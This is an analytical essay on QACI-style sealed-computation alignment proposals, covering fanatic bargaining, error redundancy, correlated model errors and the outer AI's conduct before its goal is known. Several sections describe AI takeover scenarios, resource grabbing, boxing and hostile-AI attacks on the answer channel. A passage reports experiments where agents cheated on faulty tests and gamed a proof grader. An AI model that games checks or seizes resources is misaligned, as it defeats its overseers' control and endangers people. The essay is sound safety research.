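Suppose that 99 percent of people want the same good future, which is worth 1 to each of them, and that an empty future is worth 0. The other 1 percent want an outcome that is worth −h to everybody else. If one person chosen at random decides, the expected value for each member of the large group is

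0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−h) = 0.99 − 0.01h

| What the 1 percent want for everybody else | h | Value of the lottery to the 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| An empty future | 0 | 0.99 |
| Something 100 times as bad as the good future is good | 100 | −0.01 |
| Something 1,000 times as bad | 1,000 | −9.01 |

Members of the large group should accept any certain outcome that is better for them than the lottery. When h is 100, they would rather give the 1 percent every resource in the universe, because having nothing is worth 0 to them and the lottery is worth −0.01. When h is 1,000, they would agree to a future nine times as bad as the good one is good. People who want to hurt others get more out of the bargain than people who want to be left alone, and they get more if the harm they want to do is worse.

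*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) gives an example in which a few fanatics believe that all heretics deserve the greatest possible punishment, but would settle for a lesser one if it were certain. The heretics' delegates have to act as though the greater punishment might happen, so they vote for the lesser one. A rule against empty threats would not help, because the fanatics aren't bluffing. A later reviewer noted that the problem could arise without billions of people or extreme torture, for example among five people sharing a cake if one of them is a sadist.

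In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, isn't smart enough to build the system.

One reply to Cederborg was that human preferences have limits, so no outcome can be indefinitely bad. If nothing could be more than 10 times as bad as the good future is good, the lottery would be worth at least 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 to the large group, and they would refuse any deal worse than that. This is a strong reply to the most extreme example, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the fanatics would still make everybody else lose 11 times as much as a harmless minority of the same size would. Cederborg also doubts that the limit is so low, since a clever AI could devise punishments far worse than any people can imagine.

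Dropping the imaginary lottery would remove the fanatics' threat, but then any majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everybody else. Cederborg instead suggests that a preference about a member of the parliament should count only if it expresses concern for that member's well-being or if that member agrees that it should count. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then carry no weight. As stated, though, the rule protects only people already in the parliament, so it wouldn't stop a majority from creating new people to mistreat.

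A researcher can exploit a veto if they mind the fallback less than the others do. They don't have to be a fanatic who wants everybody tortured, whom a small, carefully chosen team is unlikely to include. Suppose ten researchers have to agree and the fallback is no output. If nine of them think this would be a catastrophe and the tenth is fairly relaxed about it, the tenth can demand almost anything. Making "keep working" the fallback takes away most of this power, because nobody suffers while the talks continue, but it also takes away most of the pressure to agree.

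### Copies of one person or many different people

The simplest team consists of copies of one person. If the person is deterministic, ten copies who open the same file will vote the same way, so the vote counts one person's judgement ten times. Designers can give each copy a different starting thought, as Leake proposed with the fifty chains and as Anthropic did with nine copies of Claude. This changes what the copies think about much more than it changes what they care about.

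*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers what groups of copies could do if people learned to emulate brains. Copies from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, which others could test thoroughly by watching thousands of copies in staged situations. If the copies agree to work only briefly before fresh ones replace them, their values have no time to diverge. Such copies of a single mind could staff an entire bureaucracy or police force. Shulman thought they could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

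QACI also resets the copies for the same reason, and the same warning applies. Resetting preserves whatever decent values and good judgement the original person has, but it also preserves any subtle moral blind spot, which no outside colleague ever points out.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values may not produce as much cooperation as Shulman expected. People with identical values can still coordinate badly. Keeping values identical may also have drawbacks when copies have to adapt to different jobs. If a group allows only one version of a person, that version may be worse at every task than a specialist would be, and the group may innovate less. Hanson thought contracts, property and trade could achieve most of the same gains without shared values.

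A QACI copy's short life matters more for research than for voting. A team that has to invent a theory of human values needs specialists, but a QACI copy can't spend five years becoming one. Researchers who lived longer could, but they would become less alike. A team might therefore have long-lived specialists write drafts and have fresh copies vote on them.

The philosopher who worried about endless layers of checkers also imagined having a ghostly version that can visit any place or time and has unlimited patience. The ghost may copy itself, bring in other people, change itself and build a parliament or a whole civilisation. When one copy tries a risky change to its own mind, a crowd of others watches in case it goes wrong. The philosopher would trust the ghosts a great deal at first, but less and less as they became harder to understand, and would eventually treat them as advisers and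 keep the final decision. In a sealed computation, however, the ghosts' decision is final unless the first researchers reserve a veto for somebody who still resembles the original person.

A team of different people disagrees more, which helps it find mistakes, but its members also have conflicting interests. Somebody has to choose the members and decide how much each vote counts, and there is no neutral way to do this. A commenter on the Arbital page listed several rules that people might sincerely defend. One could give equal weight to everyone alive, to everyone who has ever lived, or to every creature whose wishes the AI could work out, or one could weight votes by present influence. The commenter added that equal weight would greatly reduce the power of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who might therefore refuse to cooperate.

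Arbital argues for starting with all living humans because that boundary is simple and includes everyone who could object. If animals or the dead ought to have a say, the living can add them later, whereas including them at the start might build in a mistake. A team of researchers could use the same argument to start small and admit others later, but the argument is much weaker for a team of ten than for eight billion people, since the team would leave out nearly everyone the result will affect.

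Shulman also suggests how groups that distrust each other could work together. Two countries, each run by copies of a different person, could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors that include copies from both sides. All the inspectors see the same evidence, send only short public messages and can raise the alarm independently. Afterwards they return to a saved state, so neither side learns the other's secrets. Designers could build the final check in a sealed computation in a similar way, using fresh copies of several people who disagree about ethics, so that a bad output would have to get past all of them. But if each person has a veto, each can also bargain with it, and the one who minds failure least will be in the strongest position.

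## How one corrupted session spreads and what redundancy can do

A careful vote at the end can't rescue the work if something spoiled it centuries earlier. A critic raised this problem in the discussion of Leake's story about Cindy. Over millions of sessions, even very unlikely accidents will happen, and the critic imagined several:

- Cindy goes out for a walk and a truck hits her, so she never sends an answer.
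- She drops a coffee cup on the keyboard and types some rubbish, which the AI reads as a mathematical command.
- Somebody else in her world builds a hostile AI. It works out that it is in a simulation, takes over the channel that carries her answer and tells the outer AI to make as many paperclips as possible.

Every session begins on the same morning, and no truck hit the real Cindy that day. But a copy of her who reads a different file behaves differently. She may leave the house ten minutes later, which affects everyone she meets. If each altered day has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, the chance of at least one fatal accident in a million such days is 63 percent.

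The hostile AI is more plausible in longer sessions, because somebody has to build it during the session and a single day leaves little time. The same critic thought that six months of work by the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours of work by one person, but would make other problems worse.

Leake replied that, at each step, a thousand copies of Cindy could each receive a slightly different version of the question. Something like a convolutional network, a neural network that combines neighbouring pieces of data, could then discard missing or garbled answers and pass on the rest. Only the start would depend on a few copies. Leake was much less confident that this would work against the hostile AI, which could probably hack the thousand copies too. Leake thought strange ideas that spread from copy to copy were unlikely, but had no other answer to them.

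### Four kinds of fault

A later copy can detect some of these faults much more easily than others.

| Fault | Example | Can a later copy detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer | The truck | Always, and so can a simple program |
| Random error | The coffee cup, or a lost minus sign | Usually, by repeating the work and comparing |
| Persuasive false idea | A bad argument that looks sound | Rarely, because it is likely to persuade her too |
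| Deliberate attack | The hostile AI | Only if the attacker is careless |

Missing answers are the easiest failure to handle. The critic suggested that some code could write "attempt 2" at the top of the question and try again. The question has to change because, if the world is deterministic, with an identical file the researcher would take the same walk and be hit by the same truck. Running a thousand copies would also nearly eliminate the problem. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of sending nothing, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 10^2000.

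QACI's evaluator skips any text that isn't valid mathematics, so an accident such as spilled coffee usually does little harm. A slip that leaves a valid expression is more dangerous. A lost minus sign, for example, could make the AI seek what it should avoid. But a second copy of the researcher doing the same work is unlikely to lose the same minus sign, so comparing the two answers would expose the mistake.

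Comparing two copies' work doesn't expose a false idea if both have read the same bad argument for it. A copy who has never seen the argument might help, but only if she can reach the right conclusion on her own before her session ends.

An attacker can search for whatever the checks miss. Suppose the network that filters the answers has a flaw that one random file in a trillion would trigger. Accidents will almost never trigger it, but an attacker who knows about it can write such a file on purpose. The critic also worried about attackers outside Cindy's world. If reality is large enough, somebody very far away might fake the scene in which she receives the file, and the AI might mistake the fake for the original. Leake wasn't confident of preventing this, but suggested using cryptography to tie the answer to a unique random key.

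### The arithmetic of a thousand stages

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use a simple formula for long chains of work. If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and nobody ever repairs an error, then

P(t steps all succeed) = p^t

Small changes in p therefore have a large effect on how long a run is likely to stay unbroken. At 99 percent reliability, the chance of an unbroken run falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, after 693.

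Now suppose the simulated researchers' work has 1,000 stages and each session has a 1 percent chance of a fault. With one copy per stage, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If three copies do each stage and the majority answer goes forward, a stage fails only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chain then succeeds 74 percent of the time. Five copies per stage raise this to 99 percent.

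These figures assume that the copies make mistakes independently. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance at each stage of a fault that hits every copy at once, the chain's chance of success is at most 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, however many copies vote.

| Copies per stage | Independent faults only | With a shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.364 |
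| 7 | 0.9997 | 0.368 |

Beyond five copies, almost all further improvement has to come from making shared faults rarer. Even with unlimited copies, a 99 percent chance of success would require shared faults to occur no more than about once in 100,000 stages.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because researchers sometimes find old mistakes and correct them. Suppose that sound work goes bad with probability f at each stage, and that bad work gets repaired with probability r. In the long run, the notes are in a bad state for this fraction of the time:

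f / (f + r)

If f is 0.01 and each copy has a 50 percent chance of spotting the fault, the notes are bad only 2 percent of the time. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting it, they are bad 91 percent of the time. A chain is much more vulnerable to a rare false idea that nobody catches than to frequent slips that the next reader will probably catch. If a false idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering the notes in each session and is never removed, there is a 99 percent chance that it will be there after 1,000 years of weekly sessions.

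### Copies that make the same mistake

Deterministic copies who open the same file all vote the same way, so a thousand of them are exactly as reliable as one.

Leake's slight variations solve part of this problem. A changed word may alter when Cindy goes for a walk, which key she hits by mistake and which line of the notes she rereads, but it is much less likely to alter which arguments she finds convincing. The thousand copies therefore have nearly independent accidents but nearly the same judgement.

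Shared mistakes can also make a large vote worse than a small one. Suppose the average fault rate is still about 1 percent, but the faults cluster. On 99 percent of stages, each copy errs with probability 0.4 percent. The other 1 percent contain a trap, such as a misleading analogy, and each copy errs there with probability 60 percent. A single copy still gets through 1,000 stages with probability 0.00004. A majority of five gets through with probability 0.001. With 1,001 copies, the probability falls back to 0.00004, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

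It is hard to measure in advance how strongly a person's errors would cluster, but researchers have measured this in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

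Models from the same company agreed with each other more than other models did. More worryingly, more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If simulated researchers follow the same pattern, a team of more accurate researchers would make fewer mistakes, but its members would share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A fresh copy acting as the final judge after a thousand years of work is like a grader assessing a more accurate model.

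People probably differ from one another more than these models do. Kim and colleagues mention a study in which people's responses to creative tasks varied much more than language models' responses. This is a reason to put different people in the sealed computation, but it is no reason to expect similar variety from copies of one person, who share far more than a training set.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

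The theory of redundancy comes from early computing, when valves and relays often failed. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. In its simplest form, three lines carry the same yes-or-no signal, and a component passes on whichever value at least two of them have. The component can fail as well. If each line is wrong with probability η and the component fails with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

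η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If lines are wrong 10 percent of the time and components fail 1 percent of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7 percent, a second reduces it to 1.4 percent, and further rounds hold it at about 1.03 percent. Repeated voting can stop errors from building up as long as the components fail less than one time in six. Von Neumann's fuller design sends each signal along a large bundle of lines, and the chance that the bundle as a whole gives the wrong result falls quickly as the number of lines grows.

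The method assumes that the parts fail independently and that their outputs are easy to compare. In the simple version, the output also can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it.

QACI can avoid this floor for yes-or-no questions because the computation counts the votes exactly, and ε is therefore zero. But two copies will never write the same research report word for word. A copy or Leake's filtering network has to judge whether two reports agree, and either can make mistakes, so ε is again above zero.

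In 2016 Christiano described a similar goal for AI systems and called it reliability amplification. The goal is to take a system that has a small chance of failing and combine several runs of it into a system that is about as capable but fails much less often. A majority vote can do this when there are only a few possible answers. For a long essay there may be no majority, so the system has to break the work into questions small enough to vote on. Like von Neumann's method, reliability amplification relies on the failures being random. If a particular question makes nearly every run fail, more runs don't help.

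### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well voting can work when its assumptions hold. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models working alone began to fail after five or six disks.

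The researchers gave every move to new instances of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each instance saw only a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other answer. If the right answer has probability p, which must be above one half, and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

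p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

In the 1,000-stage chain with independent faults of 1 percent, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9 percent chance of success and takes just over three sessions per stage on average. This uses fewer sessions than a majority of five and is more reliable, because the extra sessions go to the stages where copies disagree. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the chain. For a 90 percent chance of success, a lead of two is enough for 1,000 stages, and a lead of four is enough for a million.

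With a lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers also threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, instead of repairing it. A rambling or badly formatted answer usually meant the model had become confused. Throwing these answers away barely changed the average error rate but greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. Leake's idea of discarding garbled answers may therefore help with more than missing text, since a garbled ending can be a sign of muddled work earlier in the session.

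One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, though it looked no harder than the others. Meyerson and colleagues warn that in a long task, a single step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail. They suggest rewording the question for each instance, which is close to Leake's proposal.

The puzzle differs from research on human values in almost every way that matters for voting. The instructions included a correct strategy, every step had one right answer, and answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, not insight.

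If a session involves m separate decisions and each is right with probability p, the whole session is right with probability p^m. A copy who makes 500 decisions in a week and gets 99 percent of them right has only a 0.7 percent chance of an entirely correct week. Voting on whole weeks of work would therefore be hopeless, even if somebody could compare the files, so the copies would have to vote on much smaller claims.

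A preliminary experiment came a little closer to QACI's recursive calls. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals and on the combined results. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voters can check a plan as well as carry one out, but a bad way of splitting a multiplication is much easier to recognise than a bad way of splitting a question about ethics.

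### Errors that breed more errors

The formula p^t treats a mistake at one step as having no effect on how well people work at the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by giving language models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best model in the first group had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn more than half the time.

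The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. Very large models could handle a long record if it was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Models trained to reason before they answer were not affected by errors in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer to the earlier answers in their reasoning. Models without this training did better when the record was removed.

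A person who reads bad arithmetic is more likely to become suspicious than to start adding badly, so the effect may not carry over to simulated researchers, but the remedy probably does. A copy could answer a small question herself before reading what earlier copies concluded, so that a mistake in their notes wouldn't influence her answer. She can't do this for a result that took a hundred sessions to reach.

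### How a bad example spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a fault that agents learn from one another. In 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

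| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the record first accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that the record accepted | 94% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so only the large differences mean much. The result for rejected cheats is the most troubling one for a sealed computation. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who then read the record cheated. They may have learned a working method from it. Handover notes are more useful when they list failed approaches, but if a note describes a tempting bad idea to reject it, the next reader may learn the idea from the note.

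Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. After one round, 11 percent of the other agents were cheating on the first problem, and three rounds later 30 percent were. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

The shape of the call graph affects how easily a false idea spreads, because the links that let copies catch one another's slips also carry persuasive mistakes. In a simple model, b later copies read each note, and each reader has a chance c of adopting a false idea in it. One bad note then leads to b × c new bad notes on average, so the idea tends to spread if b × c is greater than 1. In a single chain, b is 1, and an idea needs to persuade nearly every reader to last. If a thousand copies read every note, as they might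 in a graph built for mutual checking, an idea can spread even if only 1 reader in 500 accepts it.

Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the cheat was accepted into the record, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. Simulated researchers would therefore benefit from letting objectors comment on a new idea before the notes list it as established.

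Unlike simulated researchers, the agents had no stake in the result. Their instructions also told them that what they were doing was wrong, whereas a researcher who adopts a false idea believes it. The agents also differed from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Such an agent can slow the spread in a team of different models, but copies of one person will nearly all resist a given idea or nearly all be open to it, so much depends on whom the designers choose.

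Objectors also need some power to act. The technology site tbreak described a case from 2026 in which AI agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of what they had learned. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected. They audited the fake proofs, warned others and proposed stricter checks, but they had no way to stop anyone. In a sealed computation, a right of veto could give objectors that power.

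### Texts that mislead every reader

Christiano proposed security amplification as a companion to reliability amplification. It addresses texts that cause almost every reader to fail, such as manipulative arguments. Voting is useless against such texts, so the aim is to make them harder to find.

One method is to let each copy see only a small piece of text at a time. For example, a copy with a pointer to a book could ask other copies about single sentences. A sentence gives an attacker much less room than a book, and the designers can test a person's reaction to short texts more thoroughly because there are far fewer of them.

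The method assumes that harmful texts usually need to be long, and that people can still do good work when nobody reads anything long. Both assumptions are doubtful for moral arguments, because a short slogan can mislead people and a careful argument may make sense only as a whole. QACI instead lets a copy read as much of a gigabyte file as she has time for. She could write programs that divide the file into small questions for other copies, but she would have to decide to do this before reading anything dangerous.

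Leake's filtering network has a related weakness. A network that can recognise a subtly hostile answer must in some sense process the answer's meaning, so an attacker can write an answer to manipulate the network instead of Cindy. A very simple filter that rejects only missing or malformed text is harder to fool, but it lets every well-formed attack through.

### Restoring a saved state

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers how an institution run by AI might keep the same values for millions of years. Storing the values is fairly easy, because digital error correction uses spare data to detect and undo accidental changes. Drift is more likely to come from what a mind experiences. Before an important decision, the institution could therefore start a completely reset copy of a mind and tell it only what it needs to know, much as the owner of an infected computer can often wipe it and restore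 a clean backup.

Whoever briefs the reset copy can mislead it, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies and briefing them in different ways. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and then all of them could discuss the decision. A majority vote among many slightly different minds would remove drift that is "effectively random".

QACI already resets the person before every session, but the notes carry over unchanged. If they contain a persuasive false argument, the new copy reads it starting from the same state as every earlier copy, so if it persuaded one of them, it will probably persuade her too.

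In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new one, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39 percent, so the restart removed most of the increase. The new problem came with an empty record, so the fresh agents saw no example of cheating, but researchers who spend centuries on a single problem can't start with an empty record each week.

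If the copies keep every old version of the notes, they could also restore one from before the fault. To find it, a copy can check the middle version, decide whether the fault came earlier or later, and repeat this on the remaining half. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten checks, as long as the fault stays in the notes once it has entered and the copies can recognise it.

Restarting from the old version would repeat the mistake, because the same person would read the same file. Somebody has to add a warning or change the question. The warning comes from the later, corrupted part of the chain, so it may be wrong too. An infected copy might restore the old notes to remove a correct idea that she now thinks is the infection.

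*AGI and Lock-in* suggests looking for disagreement between versions of the same mind. If a well-informed copy supports something that less-informed copies strongly oppose, this may be a sign of drift or, as with the American from 1800, of learning. A very cautious institution could avoid the problem by keeping its minds away from any reasoning that might change their values, which in the extreme case would mean halting progress in philosophy. A sealed computation can't do this, because its researchers are there to make that progress.

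A sealed computation can run the entire project many times in isolation, with no extra work for the designers. Isolation alone isn't enough. If each chain has 1,000 stages, with one copy per stage and a 1 percent fault rate at each, it would take about 23,000 chains to expect a single sound one. Isolation works better combined with voting inside each chain. Suppose five copies vote at every stage, which removes most of the random errors, and a persuasive false idea takes over a chain with probability 0.1 percent per stage. About 18 of fifty isolated chains would then finish sound.

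The 18 chains that agreed would stand out if the other 32 went wrong in different ways, but if the same weakness in the same person led most of the 32 to the same false conclusion, that conclusion would win.

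## What the outer AI does before the answer exists

The outer AI has to act long before the sealed computation could finish. A thousand years of simulated research may need more computing power than the AI will have for decades, and no real machine could run the versions of QACI that use a mathematical oracle. On its first day, the AI therefore has to choose actions by estimating what the researchers would conclude. If it estimates badly, it may do irreversible harm that they would have forbidden.

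The outer AI can predict some features of the researchers' conclusion much more easily than others. Somebody who watches a grandmaster play a beginner can be confident who will win without predicting a single move. If the research reaches 100 points where it could go either way, and the AI can predict each with 95 percent accuracy, the AI has only a 0.6 percent chance of predicting the whole path. But if every path ends in a theory of value that forbids killing everybody, the AI can still be sure that the conclusion will forbid it.

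The rules inside the computation affect how much the AI can predict. Each recursive call adds more points where the research could change direction and another chance for a false idea to enter. A majority vote among many copies is usually steadier than one copy's view, but a close vote may depend on details that nobody outside could foresee, and a veto lets one unusual copy change the result.

### The case for optimism

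Leake gives an example of an answer that would take an enormous amount of computation to derive but is easy to guess. To work out from the laws of physics what a particular person in a particular room is thinking about, a computer would have to simulate the universe from its beginning. But if the choice is between the person's father and the pope's uncle, anybody can make a good guess. An AI cleverer than people should be able to do the same, and if it can't, it can ask somebody.

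The April 2024 essay *The formal goal is a pointer* goes further and argues that any AI that keeps improving itself will eventually understand human values better than people do, whether or not it cares about them. Its designers therefore only need to give it a goal that refers to those values, without describing them. If QACI works, the AI will soon notice that its complicated goal comes down to human values, but if QACI has a flaw, the AI will notice that too and pursue whatever the flawed definition refers to.

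This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can compute the result, but it is less helpful about the period before the AI understands people well. A commenter asked what would stop the AI from making a catastrophic mistake while it was still learning what its goal meant but was already confident enough to act. One reply was that people do great harm mainly because they are overconfident, and that evolution made them so by favouring liars who believed their own lies. It added that a trained AI would probably be more rational for its level of intelligence. The person who replied was about 60 percent confident in this and would not want to stake the universe on it. They also suggested adding a "Hippocratic principle" to QACI, but had no version that avoided referring directly to a person's values and beliefs, as QACI is meant to do.

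### What the formula hides

The optimistic argument assumes that the AI can follow the same reasoning as its designers. The critic who imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash denied this. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's models of one another or ask people.

The critic objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow those models. The critic doubted that it could get one, even from the original, unhashed data, if it started with at most about a hundred times the computing power that ordinary brain emulation needs. The critic also didn't see what the AI could ask people, or how they could answer, when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

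The objection about asking is much weaker now than it was in 2012, because language models can discuss torture sensibly without a formal definition. But the AI also has to recognise that the mathematics in its goal is about the people it sees around it. One participant who was hopeful about this thought that the AI might need to assume that its surroundings come from a random draw in which simpler worlds are more likely. They saw two ways this could go wrong:

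- The AI might not make this assumption, or might be unable to reason about where its goal came from.
- It might make the assumption, decide that it lives in a simulation run by somebody with perverse motives, and draw very different conclusions from what it sees.

They expected a properly formulated decision theory to avoid both problems, but thought this needed more work.

QACI is deliberately in the same position as the hashed version, because the AI can learn nothing about Cindy from the random file until it finds her. A critic of the Cindy story pointed out that people could probably just tell the AI in English that its eventual goal is likely to count against deleting the simulated people. This message wouldn't bind the AI, but it would be good evidence about what Cindy wants.

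Another participant in that discussion, who came to think QACI was workable, called the random file an "intentional glitch token". The AI can find the file only by exploring, and everything it values depends on the file, so the participant expected it to be extremely cautious. Another worry in the discussion was that the AI might do nothing forever because it could never be sure it had found the right place. This seems unlikely for an AI that maximizes an expected score, because it can act on its best guess.

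### An AI that is friendly eventually

Participants in the 2012 discussion considered the proposal to hand control to the simulated research team after N steps. Until then, the outer AI would care about running the simulation and not about anybody outside it, so it might destroy the human world before handing over control. The participants coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for an AI that has a correct goal but doesn't yet know what that goal consists of.

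The danger arises because more resources help with nearly every goal, as noted in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI that is unsure of its goal can therefore be fairly confident that it will want energy, materials and computers, but it knows much less about what it should leave alone. More computers would also help it work out the goal, and one participant joked that it might use people's brains for the calculation.

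Another participant was less worried, arguing that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve its goal should also be able to see that it ought to do this without destroying anything. They thought the greater risk was that an AI with realistic computing power would never manage to do anything.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how confident the AI would have to be. Suppose a careful plan scores 0.6 whatever the researchers conclude. A destructive plan collects more resources, and scores 0 if they turn out to care about the harm and R if they don't. If p is the AI's probability that they care, it prefers the destructive plan when

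(1 − p) × R > 0.6

| Score of the destructive plan if the researchers don't care (R) | Confidence that keeps the AI careful (p) |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 40% |
| 10 | At least 94% |
| 1,000 | At least 99.94% |

Capping the score at 1, as Leake and Persson do, therefore helps a great deal. Without a cap, even a small chance of a strange answer that greatly rewards extra resources could outweigh everything else.

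The length of the chain affects p. Suppose the AI is certain that Cindy cares about the harm, but each session has a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a lasting fault that stops the final answer from forbidding it. With 500 sessions, the chance that the answer still forbids the harm is 61 percent, so an AI with a capped score stays careful. With 1,000 sessions, the chance is 37 percent, and the AI switches to the destructive plan. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since most faults would leave a ban on mass killing in place. But they mean that checks inside the computation, such as having five copies do each stage, can protect people outside before the answer exists.

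In Leake's story, everything depends on the AI being careful at this point. The AI guesses that its goal depends on something like a person, who probably wouldn't want everything destroyed. To find out more, it very carefully hacks the internet, takes over the world and perhaps turns large uninhabited areas into computers.

A critic asked why anybody should expect the outer AI to be so careful, and argued that people who could get an AI safely through this step would probably have solved alignment already. The reply was that the designers don't need a separate technique, because the AI avoids damage if its best guess is that damage is bad according to its goal. This is reasonable as long as the AI makes that guess before it becomes dangerous, but nothing in the definition ensures that it will. Leake lists this gap among QACI's open problems.

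One suggestion was to look for ways to check the AI's guesses before deploying it. For example, the designers could compare its predictions with what the real Cindy writes in a few practice sessions. This would test how well it predicts one session, but not how well it predicts the end of a chain of thousands of sessions.

A participant in 2012 pointed out that an AI with a goal as complex as coherent extrapolated volition might also destroy the world before it understood the goal. The reply was that other designs might give the AI some technical understanding of human values from the start, whereas in a sealed computation all of it has to come from the researchers' eventual answer.

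### Running the program or returning one action

Leake's insulated goal-program gives up the outside world, so the AI already knows what to do with every resource and doesn't have to predict anybody's values. Leake suggested that the program might be able to simulate Earth again if it could use quantum computers.

The later design in *one-shot AI, delegating embedded agency and decision theory* is meant to keep a fixed answer without this loss. Its AI returns only the action it expects the researchers to score highest, and then stops.

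| | Insulated goal-program | One-shot QACI |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI tries to do | Run the program unaltered | Return the action the researchers would score highest |
| Does it have to guess their conclusions? | No | Yes |
| What happens to the world outside | It becomes computing hardware | It depends on the action |

While the one-shot AI is choosing an action, more computing power could help it find one with a higher score. Leake accepts that this AI doesn't care about the world around it and would kill everyone for more hardware if it could. The designers therefore have to box it, which means cutting off every way it could affect the world except the action it returns. The box has to prevent harmful side effects, such as attacks through flaws in the AI's hardware, because Leake's plan doesn't try to make the AI itself avoid them.

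The action can bring the same danger back, because *one-shot AI* accepts that the best choice might be to launch a second AI that acquires computing power to answer the original question. That would be much like the takeover in the Cindy story. The advantage is that the researchers' score covers the decision to launch the second AI, so a reckless launch gets a low score. But the boxed AI has to predict that score correctly before it has access to the outside world, when it has had less chance to learn about the person whose judgement it is predicting.

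A reader asked whether the AI could look for an action with a decent chance of saving the world, instead of the best possible one. The AI would then have less use for extra hardware. It would also be less likely to choose an action only because it had overestimated that action's score, since a longer search turns up more overestimates. But it would have no reason to prefer the gentlest of the acceptable actions.

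The output might also be advice. A comment on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* suggests that stronger systems might output instructions for solving corrigibility (making AI that lets people correct it). People could study the instructions before following them, but an AI that maximizes a score might write them to manipulate its readers.

Scoring actions also lets the designers postpone decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because the researchers can choose a theory when they score the actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was not convinced that people had to settle this subject themselves rather than leave it to an AI, but thought that maximizing the expected value of outcomes might be a very useful principle for organizing a system and that scoring actions might not be a satisfactory replacement.

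### Influence without messages

The seal stops the AI from sending the researchers threats or instructions to stop early, but the AI can still influence them if they predict its behaviour and let that prediction shape their answer.

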